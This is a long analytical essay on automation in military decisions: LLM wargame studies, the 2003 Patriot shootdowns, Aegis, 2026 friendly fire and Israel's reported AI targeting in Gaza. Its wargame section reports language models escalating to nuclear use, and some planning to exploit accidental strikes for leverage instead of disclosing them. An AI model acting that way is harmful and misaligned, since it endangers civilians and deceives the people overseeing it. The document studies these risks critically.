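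The game's rules partly explain this. The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. The score rewarded something other than a sensible outcome, as did the points for bridge crossings in the COA-GPT experiment. A model that made a concession would usually have lost territory, so the lack of concessions is weaker evidence of a warlike disposition than it first seems.

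The written scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, both leaders read that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent finished its preparations, so a model that launched was carrying out the stated intent. Another included a warning about the destruction of the whole regime and the statement that "all options must be considered".

The resource scenario is more worrying because its text didn't mention nuclear weapons. Two states were competing for the last accessible deposits of strategic minerals, and whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get the entire mining concession. GPT-5.2 won both its games in this scenario, and in each it went at least as far as a limited nuclear strike. Most officers would assume that a mining concession doesn't justify nuclear war, and a commander wouldn't think to write that down.

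Payne acknowledges that the scenarios differed in their stories as well as their deadlines, so the tournament can't isolate the effect of time pressure. The win rates are also rough because there were only 21 games.

Some of the gap between the two studies comes from counting. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. If each side had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, the chance of at least one use in 16 turns would be

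1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48.

Nearly half of such games would therefore involve nuclear use, even though each decision looked safe on its own. The scoring, the deadlines and the presence of an opponent probably explain most of the rest. An armed force that wants to use a model throughout a long crisis should test it in long simulated crises and report results per crisis as well as per answer.

### The same aim in different words

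Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A headquarters that asked only once could not tell that the advice could easily have been different.

Reducing the randomness in a model's answers would make them more consistent, but they could still be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most stable answers to the crisis questions and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

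On average, the models also recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of responses) than when advising the United States (about 10%). Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use and the models may have been following known doctrine. Even so, telling a model which state it is advising introduces assumptions that the user never stated.

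Added sentences had smaller effects. When the researchers wrote that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no reliable change.

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the scenario emphasised possible coercion by the United States. In the English-language runs, wording that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back to near its starting level. This is encouraging because it suggests that models respond to stated limits.

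*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) makes the best case against alarm. Elbaum and Panter reran a simplified version of the 2024 simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and added fewer than 50 words to its instructions. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, since users without technical training can make these changes for free.

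The result is useful, although it comes from one small model and ten runs per setting. A short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%, so background knowledge helped far less than an instruction about what to consider. Even with the best instruction, scores rose over the 14 days, though they ended about 40% lower than in the unmodified runs. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that let itself be conquered could have scored very well.

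If 50 well-chosen words can halve escalation, careless wording might increase it without the writer realizing it. Suppose a commander wants to stop attacks on a port. One staff officer writes "Prevent further attacks on the port." Another writes "Show the enemy by Friday that we will not tolerate attacks on the port. The alliance depends on it." A subordinate who knows the commander and the rules of engagement would probably draft much the same plan from either. A language model might draft a more escalatory plan from the second, because it adds a deadline, a test of resolve and a threat to survival, all of which resemble features of the scenarios in which models escalated.

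A commander's intent is short because the reader is expected to fill in what it leaves unstated. Drinkall's results suggest that models do this differently. Given the same aims, one model reached civilian targets in a sixth of its simulated wars and another in two-thirds. Whoever chooses the model therefore also chooses some of the unwritten limits.

Stating the important limits explicitly should help, and separate software can enforce those that are easy to test, such as a no-strike list. For the rest, a staff could check whether the plans depend too much on how the intent is worded. It could write the intent in ten ways and run each version ten times. If some versions produce plans that rely on blockades and others produce plans that rely on air strikes, the wording is affecting the choice, and the commander can decide which method was meant. Generating the 100 drafts would take little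 time, though somebody would have to sort them.

### Games, exercises and human players

The models may have behaved as they did because they recognised that the crises were simulated, which a capable model could easily have guessed. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation, but the countries had names like Red and Purple. Drinkall's instructions mentioned "simulated resources".

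In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Simulations may therefore overstate how likely a model would be to recommend a strike if a government asked it plainly in a real emergency.

The results are still relevant to military planning despite this objection, because much of that planning looks like a game. Staffs write plans for wars that may never happen and test them in exercises with invented countries. If a model is less careful when it treats a request as hypothetical, it will be less careful with these plans too, and a headquarters may later carry one out. A model may also be unable to tell an exercise from a real crisis, since both can reach it as text in the same format.

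People also escalate in wargames, so the models' behavior needs to be compared with theirs. The studies by Drinkall, by Payne, and by Jensen and colleagues make no such comparison. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier wargames in which people tended to be more cautious than the models in their study, but those were different games. Lamparth and colleagues compared people and models directly and found the models more aggressive, but they tested models that nobody would choose now. It is therefore unproven whether today's models are more dangerous than experienced officers in the same crisis.

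Historical evidence can't easily fill the gap. Payne points out that we have only about 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, and every great-power crisis in that time ended without their use. That may be due to a strong taboo or to some luck.

As with formal rules of engagement, only a test that gives officers and software the same cases could settle this. Jensen and colleagues note that experts often disagree sharply, so the test would need a wide range of experts. If officers gave different answers to the same question, nobody should expect a model to give the same answer every time.

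### When both sides use machines

Before language models were capable enough for this role, RAND, an American research organisation, studied what might happen when machines make decisions on both sides of a conflict. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes a wargame in which players had AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The players signalled resolve through the level of autonomy they gave their systems, so granting more autonomy became a kind of threat. The systems' speed then led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND calls the work exploratory, and the wargame shows that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

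A simple calculation shows how escalation can occur even when nobody wants it. Suppose that two sides set their software to answer any drone attack with one of equal size, and that each side's sensors count 10% more drones than there are. The first side sends 10 drones. The second counts 11 and sends 11. The first counts about 12 and sends 12. After *n* replies, the attack has grown to

10 × 1.1ⁿ drones,

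which is about 108 after 25 replies. Both systems have followed a rule that seems proportionate, and neither commander has decided to escalate. If the sensors missed 10% of the drones instead, the exchange would die away. The outcome depends on a small error that neither side may know about.

This arithmetic is the same at any speed, but faster replies leave people less time to interrupt the exchange. If each reply takes six hours, 25 replies take just over six days, long enough for somebody to notice the pattern and telephone the other capital. If each reply takes one minute, they take 25 minutes.

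Fast replies also make restraint harder to communicate. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If a commander pauses for an hour to invite talks, software that reacts only to attacks has no way to represent the invitation, and software that looks for weakness might treat the pause as a sign that the commander has run out of drones.

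Payne's games contain similar misreadings, even though the models could send messages and explain themselves at length. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Across the tournament, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, so most attempts to frighten the other side into backing down failed.

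The games also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with a more severe one, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. GPT-5.2 once ordered several tactical nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into an all-out nuclear attack. Payne set the accident rate, so the models' responses to accidents are more informative than how often they occurred. The models could have disclosed an accident in a public statement, but some planned to exploit it because it made them look more dangerous.

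Both sides could reduce these risks by slowing their systems or requiring a person to approve any reply above a certain size. But a side that waits while its opponent doesn't may lose forces, so each has a reason to shorten the delay. An agreed limit would work better than a unilateral one, but each side would find it hard to verify a setting in the other's software.

Testing is also harder with two systems than with one, because an armed force can rehearse repeatedly with its own software and still learn little about a crisis with an opponent whose software it has never seen. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in Payne's alliance scenario, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When Claude Sonnet 4 played against itself in another scenario, the game turned nuclear on turn 4 and was over by turn 7. The scenarios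 differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but the alliance scenario also escalated much further when GPT-5.2 faced Claude, reaching the level of a nuclear attack on a homeland military base. GPT-5.2 itself never went beyond a demonstration explosion in that scenario.

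## Automated engagement rules in air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air-defence crews used automated engagement rules long before anyone tried to plan military operations with language models. The US Army's Patriot system, in service since 1984, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and, in automatic mode, fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March, a missile hit a British Tornado over Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

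Most parts of the system did what their designers and commanders had specified. But the specifications suited a war with many enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft in the air, and in Iraq it was the other way round.

### From radar track to launch

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The crew's main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, but this missile seemed to be heading for their own radar. They sent an electronic identification query, got no reply and fired.

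A British Board of Inquiry investigated. Its findings, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), make it possible to compare each layer with what it was supposed to do:

| Layer | Specification | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Track classification | Match an object's flight to stored descriptions of threats | The descending Tornado matched an anti-radiation missile |
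| Missile criteria | Cover the anti-radiation missiles available worldwide | They did, and were therefore very broad |
| Identification signal | Draw a coded reply from any friendly aircraft | No reply came |
| Self-defence rule | Let a crew destroy an anti-radiation missile attacking it | The crew complied with the rule |
| Crew | React quickly, engage early, trust the system | They fired, with about a minute to decide |

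Only the identification signal failed to work as intended. The battery's encrypted query was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's equipment had passed its ground check, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Aircraft without a working signal had a procedure to follow, but the Tornado's crew didn't know they needed it.

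The Patriot software treated the Tornado's lack of a reply to the identification query as one sign that it was a hostile missile. The missing reply also left the crew with nothing to contradict the missile symbol on their screen. Neither a missile nor an aircraft with a failed transponder replies, so the query could not distinguish between them.

The self-defence rule was also a weaker check than it seems. It allowed the crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile, but the software determined what counted as one. In effect, a test of flight profile had replaced a judgment about hostile intent, and whoever wrote the missile criteria had made most of that judgment in advance. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

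The Board also blamed the battery's "autonomous" operation, meaning its isolation from headquarters rather than software running alone. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. A wider picture of the airspace would probably have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The Tornado followed the return procedures correctly, but the planners who wrote them hadn't allowed for where the batteries were or where their missiles could reach.

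The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had waited before firing. According to the Board, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

### An order to get ready

Commanders reacted by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, so people would get a second look at each target. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s and worked on the Army's assessment of the human causes of the shootdowns.

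Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only for the batteries to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it in the rush. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found White's aircraft instead.

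This happened because the new precaution, keeping the launchers on standby, had made a routine preparatory step the last human decision before a launch. The director's intent was clear in ordinary English, but the software represented only the change in launcher status.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and a case of hindsight bias, and he doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. His objection has merit, because the reprimand deals with one officer's slowness in the last seconds, when any director who used "ready" in its usual sense could have made the same mistake.

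### Rules for a heavier attack

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft don't fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot's contractor adapted Safeguard's engagement logic for much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft are common and tracks are harder to identify.

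When Patriot entered service, Army guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews turned it on during the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles were too fast for anything slower. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were lost, and the Army came to trust the mode. It then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 working paper. By his account, one of the Army's technical investigators told him after the shootdowns that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

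The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached much the same conclusion. It found that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software. In 30 days of war, however, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Those proportions matter a great deal. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500, which looks excellent. But the batteries made only 11 engagements, the nine missiles and the two aircraft, so nearly one in five was against a friend. Suppose the same batteries had faced 900 missiles while friendly aircraft flew only 4,100 sorties. At the same rate per sortie, they would have shot down on average

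4,100 × 2/41,000 = 0.2 friendly aircraft,

or one for every 4,500 missiles. A commander who had seen only that war would reasonably have called the system safe.

Two events are too few to establish a reliable rate, and the rate would also depend on how many batteries were observing aircraft. The Defense Science Board notes that with some 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to kill somebody.

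Patriot had failed in the opposite way in 1991, by not stopping a real threat. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts how a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 US soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The computer became less precise the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they wrongly doubted that crews would leave the computer running for so long.

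*Machine Failing* argues that accidents like these begin in procurement, where contractors settle the design early and soldiers can comment only once changes are expensive. The shootdowns of 2003 partly support this, because the broad missile criteria and the all-or-nothing automatic mode were design choices. But the missing codes and the radio equipment in transit were failures of wartime organisation, which better software development would not have prevented.

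### Why the crews didn't object

Automation bias, which experiments have shown to exist, is a common explanation for why the crews accepted the software's reports. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task, and gave some of them a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

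Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment closer to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same holds for weapon crews, a short course could produce more misplaced trust than no course. However, the participants were members of the public who faced no danger, and general knowledge of AI isn't the same as knowing where a particular radar makes mistakes.

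Automation bias explains only part of what happened in 2003. The Army had taught its crews to trust the system, so when they accepted its classification they were following their training as much as misjudging the situation. At the battery that shot down the Tornado, even a more sceptical crew would have had little to check the classification against, because there was no identification reply and the link to headquarters was poor. They could have waited, but their firing doctrine was to engage early.

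Supervision is difficult even for diligent operators. Hawley quotes an Army general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People watching a system that nearly always works lose concentration, and then need time to understand the situation when something goes wrong. The British Board called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but Hawley objects to the training standard, which rewarded memorised drills and included too few difficult cases. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever authority the crew has on paper.

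### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system gives its users more influence over the automation than Patriot did. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes how a ship's officers write "doctrine statements", which specify how the system should respond to tracks with a given speed, altitude, range or identity. The captain approves them before use. A ship in a strait full of airliners can therefore have tighter rules than one expecting a mass missile attack in the open ocean. According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode gave its operators few such points of control. Aegis officers can do more of their thinking before a threat appears, though they still have to foresee the situation.

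It also can't prevent people from misreading the system's output. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain, who was already fighting Iranian gunboats, took it for an attacking fighter. The crew's misreading of correct data is nearly the reverse of what happened in the Patriot cases. *Machine Failing* nevertheless includes the Vincennes among its accidents rooted in software development, since correct data are little use if a crew under stress can't easily take them in.

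Aegis crews have also made mistakes more recently. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea (Associated Press, *2 US Navy pilots shot down over Red Sea*, 2024).

### When there is no time to deliberate

The strongest argument for automatic fire is that incoming missiles leave no time for anything else. Hawley accepts this for ballistic missiles, because engaging one is too complex and too quick for people to control each step. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had instead faced 12 missiles in the same minute, it would have had five seconds for each. Operators who trust the software too little can be overwhelmed in such an attack. Patriot also did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths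 among coalition forces.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. This restriction carried its own risk, because approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. Hawley thinks it effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that the coalition was lucky Iraq fired no more missiles.

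This argument justifies automatic fire against a mass missile attack. It is weaker for the Tornado, because the crew had about a minute and the software might have corrected itself if they had waited longer. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, so the crew can hardly be blamed for firing. But most of the opportunities to prevent the shootdown came before the Tornado took off, when officers could have narrowed the missile criteria, loaded the missing codes or moved the aircraft's route without the pressure of an incoming missile. These earlier decisions matter more when a crew has less time to decide whether to fire.

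### What changed afterwards

The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's identification signal after take-off and making the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of failure. The Defense Science Board wanted to fix the encrypted signal, provide safe return corridors for aircraft, improve the sharing of radar information and give Patriot's operators more control. It was puzzled that nobody had permanently fixed the signal, which had performed poorly in many exercises.

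According to Hawley, the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right. It added oversight of engagement decisions and based some training on incidents like those of 2003 to teach soldiers to question the system's classifications. But by 2017, courses were not much longer, and routine reassignments still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred when the Army tested software upgrades, especially when a test departed from its script.

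Giving operators more control was a sensible response to the shootdowns, but Hawley's evidence on supervision shows that its benefit is limited. Operators who have more control but the same training, the same isolation and still only a minute to decide may well fire on a friendly aircraft again.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Public accounts of the friendly-fire losses in the 2026 war with Iran mostly point to fighter pilots, not automated batteries. On the morning of 2 March, local time, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first official statement, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", a phrase readers could easily take to mean a missile battery.

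Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* soon reported otherwise. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account that a single Kuwaiti jet fired three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reports that the pilots of an Iranian raid later took credit for the confusion on state television, though they had an obvious reason to exaggerate their part.

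The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed 81 US aircraft lost or damaged by early October and attributed only these three to friendly fire. In another case, on 4 December, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted the F-16 by mistake.

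Software may still have played a part, since fighter pilots also rely on radar, identification signals and shared tracks. These losses also do not show that automated batteries have become safer. Judging that would require data on how many friendly aircraft the batteries tracked and how often they nearly fired. The Kuwaiti case does suggest that removing the automation would not end friendly fire. A pilot apparently made the same kind of mistake as the Patriot crews three times within minutes, while both friendly aircraft and incoming drones were in the air.

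## Casualty limits and machine-generated target lists: Israel's systems in Gaza

An Israeli officer choosing whom to bomb in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 told reporters that he spent about 20 seconds on each man before approving a strike on the man's home. Officers in his position mostly faced no deadline like that of Patriot crews, who had about a minute to decide because a missile might have been on its way. He had so little time because the target list was so long. By the same account, software had marked as many as 37,000 people, and a general policy fixed how many civilians each strike could endanger.

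Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine with the news site Local Call, draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who had worked with the systems. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), by Kingsley and other New York Times reporters, draws on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Most of these people spoke anonymously, the software is secret, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

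### What the software proposed

The two investigations, together with a technical review by Human Rights Watch (2024), describe four tools:

| Tool | Reported inputs | Output | Reported next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents | A rating from 1 to 100 for how likely a person is to be a militant | Officers set a threshold and treated people above it as potential targets |
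| The Gospel (Habsora) | Phone calls, satellite images, phone signals | Buildings and other sites to attack | Analysts examined the proposals |
| Where's Daddy? | Phone locations of people already marked | An alert when a person enters a given place, often the family home | An officer marked the house for bombing |
| Civilian estimate | Pre-war residents and current phone use in the area | The number of civilians in a building | Officers compared it with the limit |

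Lavender reportedly learned from data on known militants and then looked for similar people. Human Rights Watch believes that it used positive-unlabelled learning, in which the training data includes confirmed examples of one group but none of the other. The software can learn what known militants have in common, but its training data doesn't identify which of the remaining people are civilians. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests features for a similar "target machine", such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones, which many civilians also do in a war.

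In an online statement, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes the tools very differently. It calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that the database is a list of people whom forces may attack. It says the Gospel only suggests where an analyst should look. Under the process it describes, a trained analyst must examine each proposal independently, a second officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

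Part of this disagreement is about names. In a February 2023 lecture, Unit 8200's head of data science described software that rated people by their likely links to militants, so such software existed whether or not it was called "Lavender". The lecture doesn't show how officers used it in the war. Kingsley reports that practice varied between units. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. That reply is weak evidence of what hurried units did, though it may well describe the IDF's written procedure accurately.

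### Ten per cent of 37,000

According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred Lavender targets about two weeks into the war and found that the system had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For alleged junior militants, officers only had to check that the target was a man, which they could usually tell from the target's voice. This check could reveal that a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not that it had passed to his brother.

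If 10% of a list of 37,000 is wrong, the list contains

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people who don't belong on it.

This figure is a calculation, not a count of victims. The size of the list kept changing, nobody has published how many of the people on it the military attacked, and a strike could kill a whole family or miss its target.

For a commander deciding whether to bomb a listed man's house, the relevant error rate is the share of listed people who were wrongly listed, which is one in ten. The same error rate looks much lower when the 3,700 people wrongly listed are counted against Gaza's 2.3 million residents, at about one in 620. Patriot's record in 2003 also looked good per aircraft and bad per engagement.

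The true error rate could also have been worse than 10%. The check on the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and civil defence, but the law allows attacks on members of its military wing. One source said the developers had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. Officers also lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. If 95% of the 20,000 highest-rated people were militants and the full list of 37,000 was 90% right, only 84% of the other 17,000 would be militants. The error rate among those 17,000 would be about three times the rate among the first 20,000, while the average would still be the 10% the army had approved.

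The army accepted this risk to save time. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours, or more than 2,300 eight-hour shifts, at half an hour each. One intelligence source defended the choice by arguing that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. That reasoning considers only the value of the target and leaves out how much a longer check could matter to a man who is on the list by mistake.

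### A number set once

The limits on civilian deaths were rules of engagement in numerical form. The military has four risk levels, which allow no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten or up to 20. On 7 October, at 1 p.m., an order made the highest level the standard and extended it to strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. The two investigations differ on details:

| Period or target | Civilians allowed per strike | Source |
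|---|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often none, sometimes five, rarely ten or more | Kingsley |
| From 7 October 2023 | Up to 20, for targets of any rank | Kingsley |
| Junior militants, first weeks | 15 or 20, with a drop to five in between | +972 Magazine |
| A few senior commanders | More than 100 | Both |
| Low-ranking militants posing no imminent threat, from 5 November 2023 | More than ten only with special permission | Kingsley |

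For comparison, an American general told a defence magazine that in the war against Islamic State, the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero.

A limit of this kind has far more effect on a long list than on a short one. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 houses, each with one militant, and that the civilians are spread as follows:

| Civilians in the house | Houses | Average per house | Civilians at risk |
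|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| 6 to 10 | 400 | 8 | 3,200 |
| 11 to 20 | 300 | 14 | 4,200 |

In an invented example, a casualty limit of five permits 300 strikes, which endanger 900 civilians. A limit of ten permits 700 strikes and endangers 4,100. A limit of 20 permits all 1,000 strikes and endangers 8,300. The highest limit is four times the lowest but endangers about nine times as many civilians, because it permits strikes on more houses and the added houses hold more people. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. described the same effect in reverse. He said attacking became really difficult when the limit fell to five, because officers couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was at home.

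Under a per-house limit, no officer has to approve the total number of civilian deaths. In +972 Magazine's podcast interview *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham recalls a source reasoning that 40,000 suspected militants meant 40,000 houses. At 20 civilians per house, the policy would in principle have permitted 800,000 civilian deaths, more than a third of Gaza's population. The supply of bombs, the difficulty of finding people and later changes of policy, rather than the limit, kept deaths far below that number.

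An order of 8 October limited the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger to 500 a day, which would permit 25 strikes at 20 civilians each. Officials called the cap a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told Kingsley that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. The military removed it two days later, after which officers could approve as many strikes as they believed were legal. Schmitt's worry was reasonable, but removing the cap left only the limits on individual strikes.

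### An estimate from empty houses

A casualty limit protects civilians only if somebody knows roughly how many are in the building. Kingsley reports that when officers lacked the time to watch or listen to a particular house, they routinely used a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. The calculation was

estimated civilians = pre-war residents of the building × share of the sector's residents who remained.

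If half of a sector's residents seemed to have left, the model counted five people in a house that used to hold ten. It subtracted people who fled but did not add them to the houses where they took shelter.

On 16 November 2023, a strike that the military said targeted a tunnel hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. By then 52 were inside, according to two brothers who survived, and at least 42 died. If a fifth of the sector's residents had remained, the model would have estimated about three civilians in the house. If nobody had left the sector, it would have estimated 16, still within the limit of 20 that applied in October. Lowering the limit to ten or even five would not have ruled out a strike with an estimate of three, because the error was in the estimate.

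The errors were also likely to be undercounts of civilians. People whose phones have no power or signal seem to have left. Israel had cut Gaza's power lines and the bombing had damaged the phone network, so the campaign made inhabited areas look empty. Human Rights Watch also found population figures matching a ten-year-old census in data that the military had apparently published online by mistake. It could not confirm what the military used them for.

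Even a correct estimate soon went out of date. Eight officers told Kingsley's team that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In one case in mid-November, officers had last checked on a money changer seven hours before the strike. The money changer survived because he had left, but the strike killed two women.

The uncertainties affect the other side of the proportionality assessment too. Suppose that a name on the list is right nine times in ten, the phone still belongs to that man nine times in ten, and he is still at home when the bomb lands eight times in ten. If these are independent, the strike has a

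0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65

chance of hitting a militant. Only the first figure comes from the reporting. An officer who counts the military advantage as certain overstates it by about half, while the danger to the neighbours is the same whoever the target turns out to be.

Counting the dead after strikes could have exposed these faults, but 11 officers said the military rarely tried to. +972 Magazine's sources said it had dropped the usual check after strikes on junior militants to save time. Officers often did not know whether the target had died. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. American special operations officers began warning their Israeli counterparts in November that the civilian estimates were badly wrong. The military did not answer the Times's questions about the model, but says it assesses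 collateral damage using all reasonably available information.

### More targets

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of an exchange in the cabinet two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 air strikes on targets in Gaza, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the figure was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets.

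Before the war, officers had worked from a "target bank" of a few hundred carefully researched people and places. The air force used up much of it within days, and five officers told Kingsley's team that many of their colleagues were then encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. Another source said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. The army had announced attacks on 15,000 targets by 10 November and on more than 22,000 by mid-December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

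The war's stated objective was to destroy Hamas's ability to fight. Targets are easier to count than that ability, and a unit that has to report a daily target count can always raise it. It can lower the rating threshold, broaden the definition of an operative, or move from rocket launchers, of which there are hundreds, to family homes, of which there are tens of thousands. Each target added this way probably contributes less to defeating Hamas than the earlier ones did. One source called the junior militants "garbage targets". US doctrine would call this target servicing. The software made it much faster. Israeli officers have said publicly that such tools produce as many targets in days as staffs used to find in a year.

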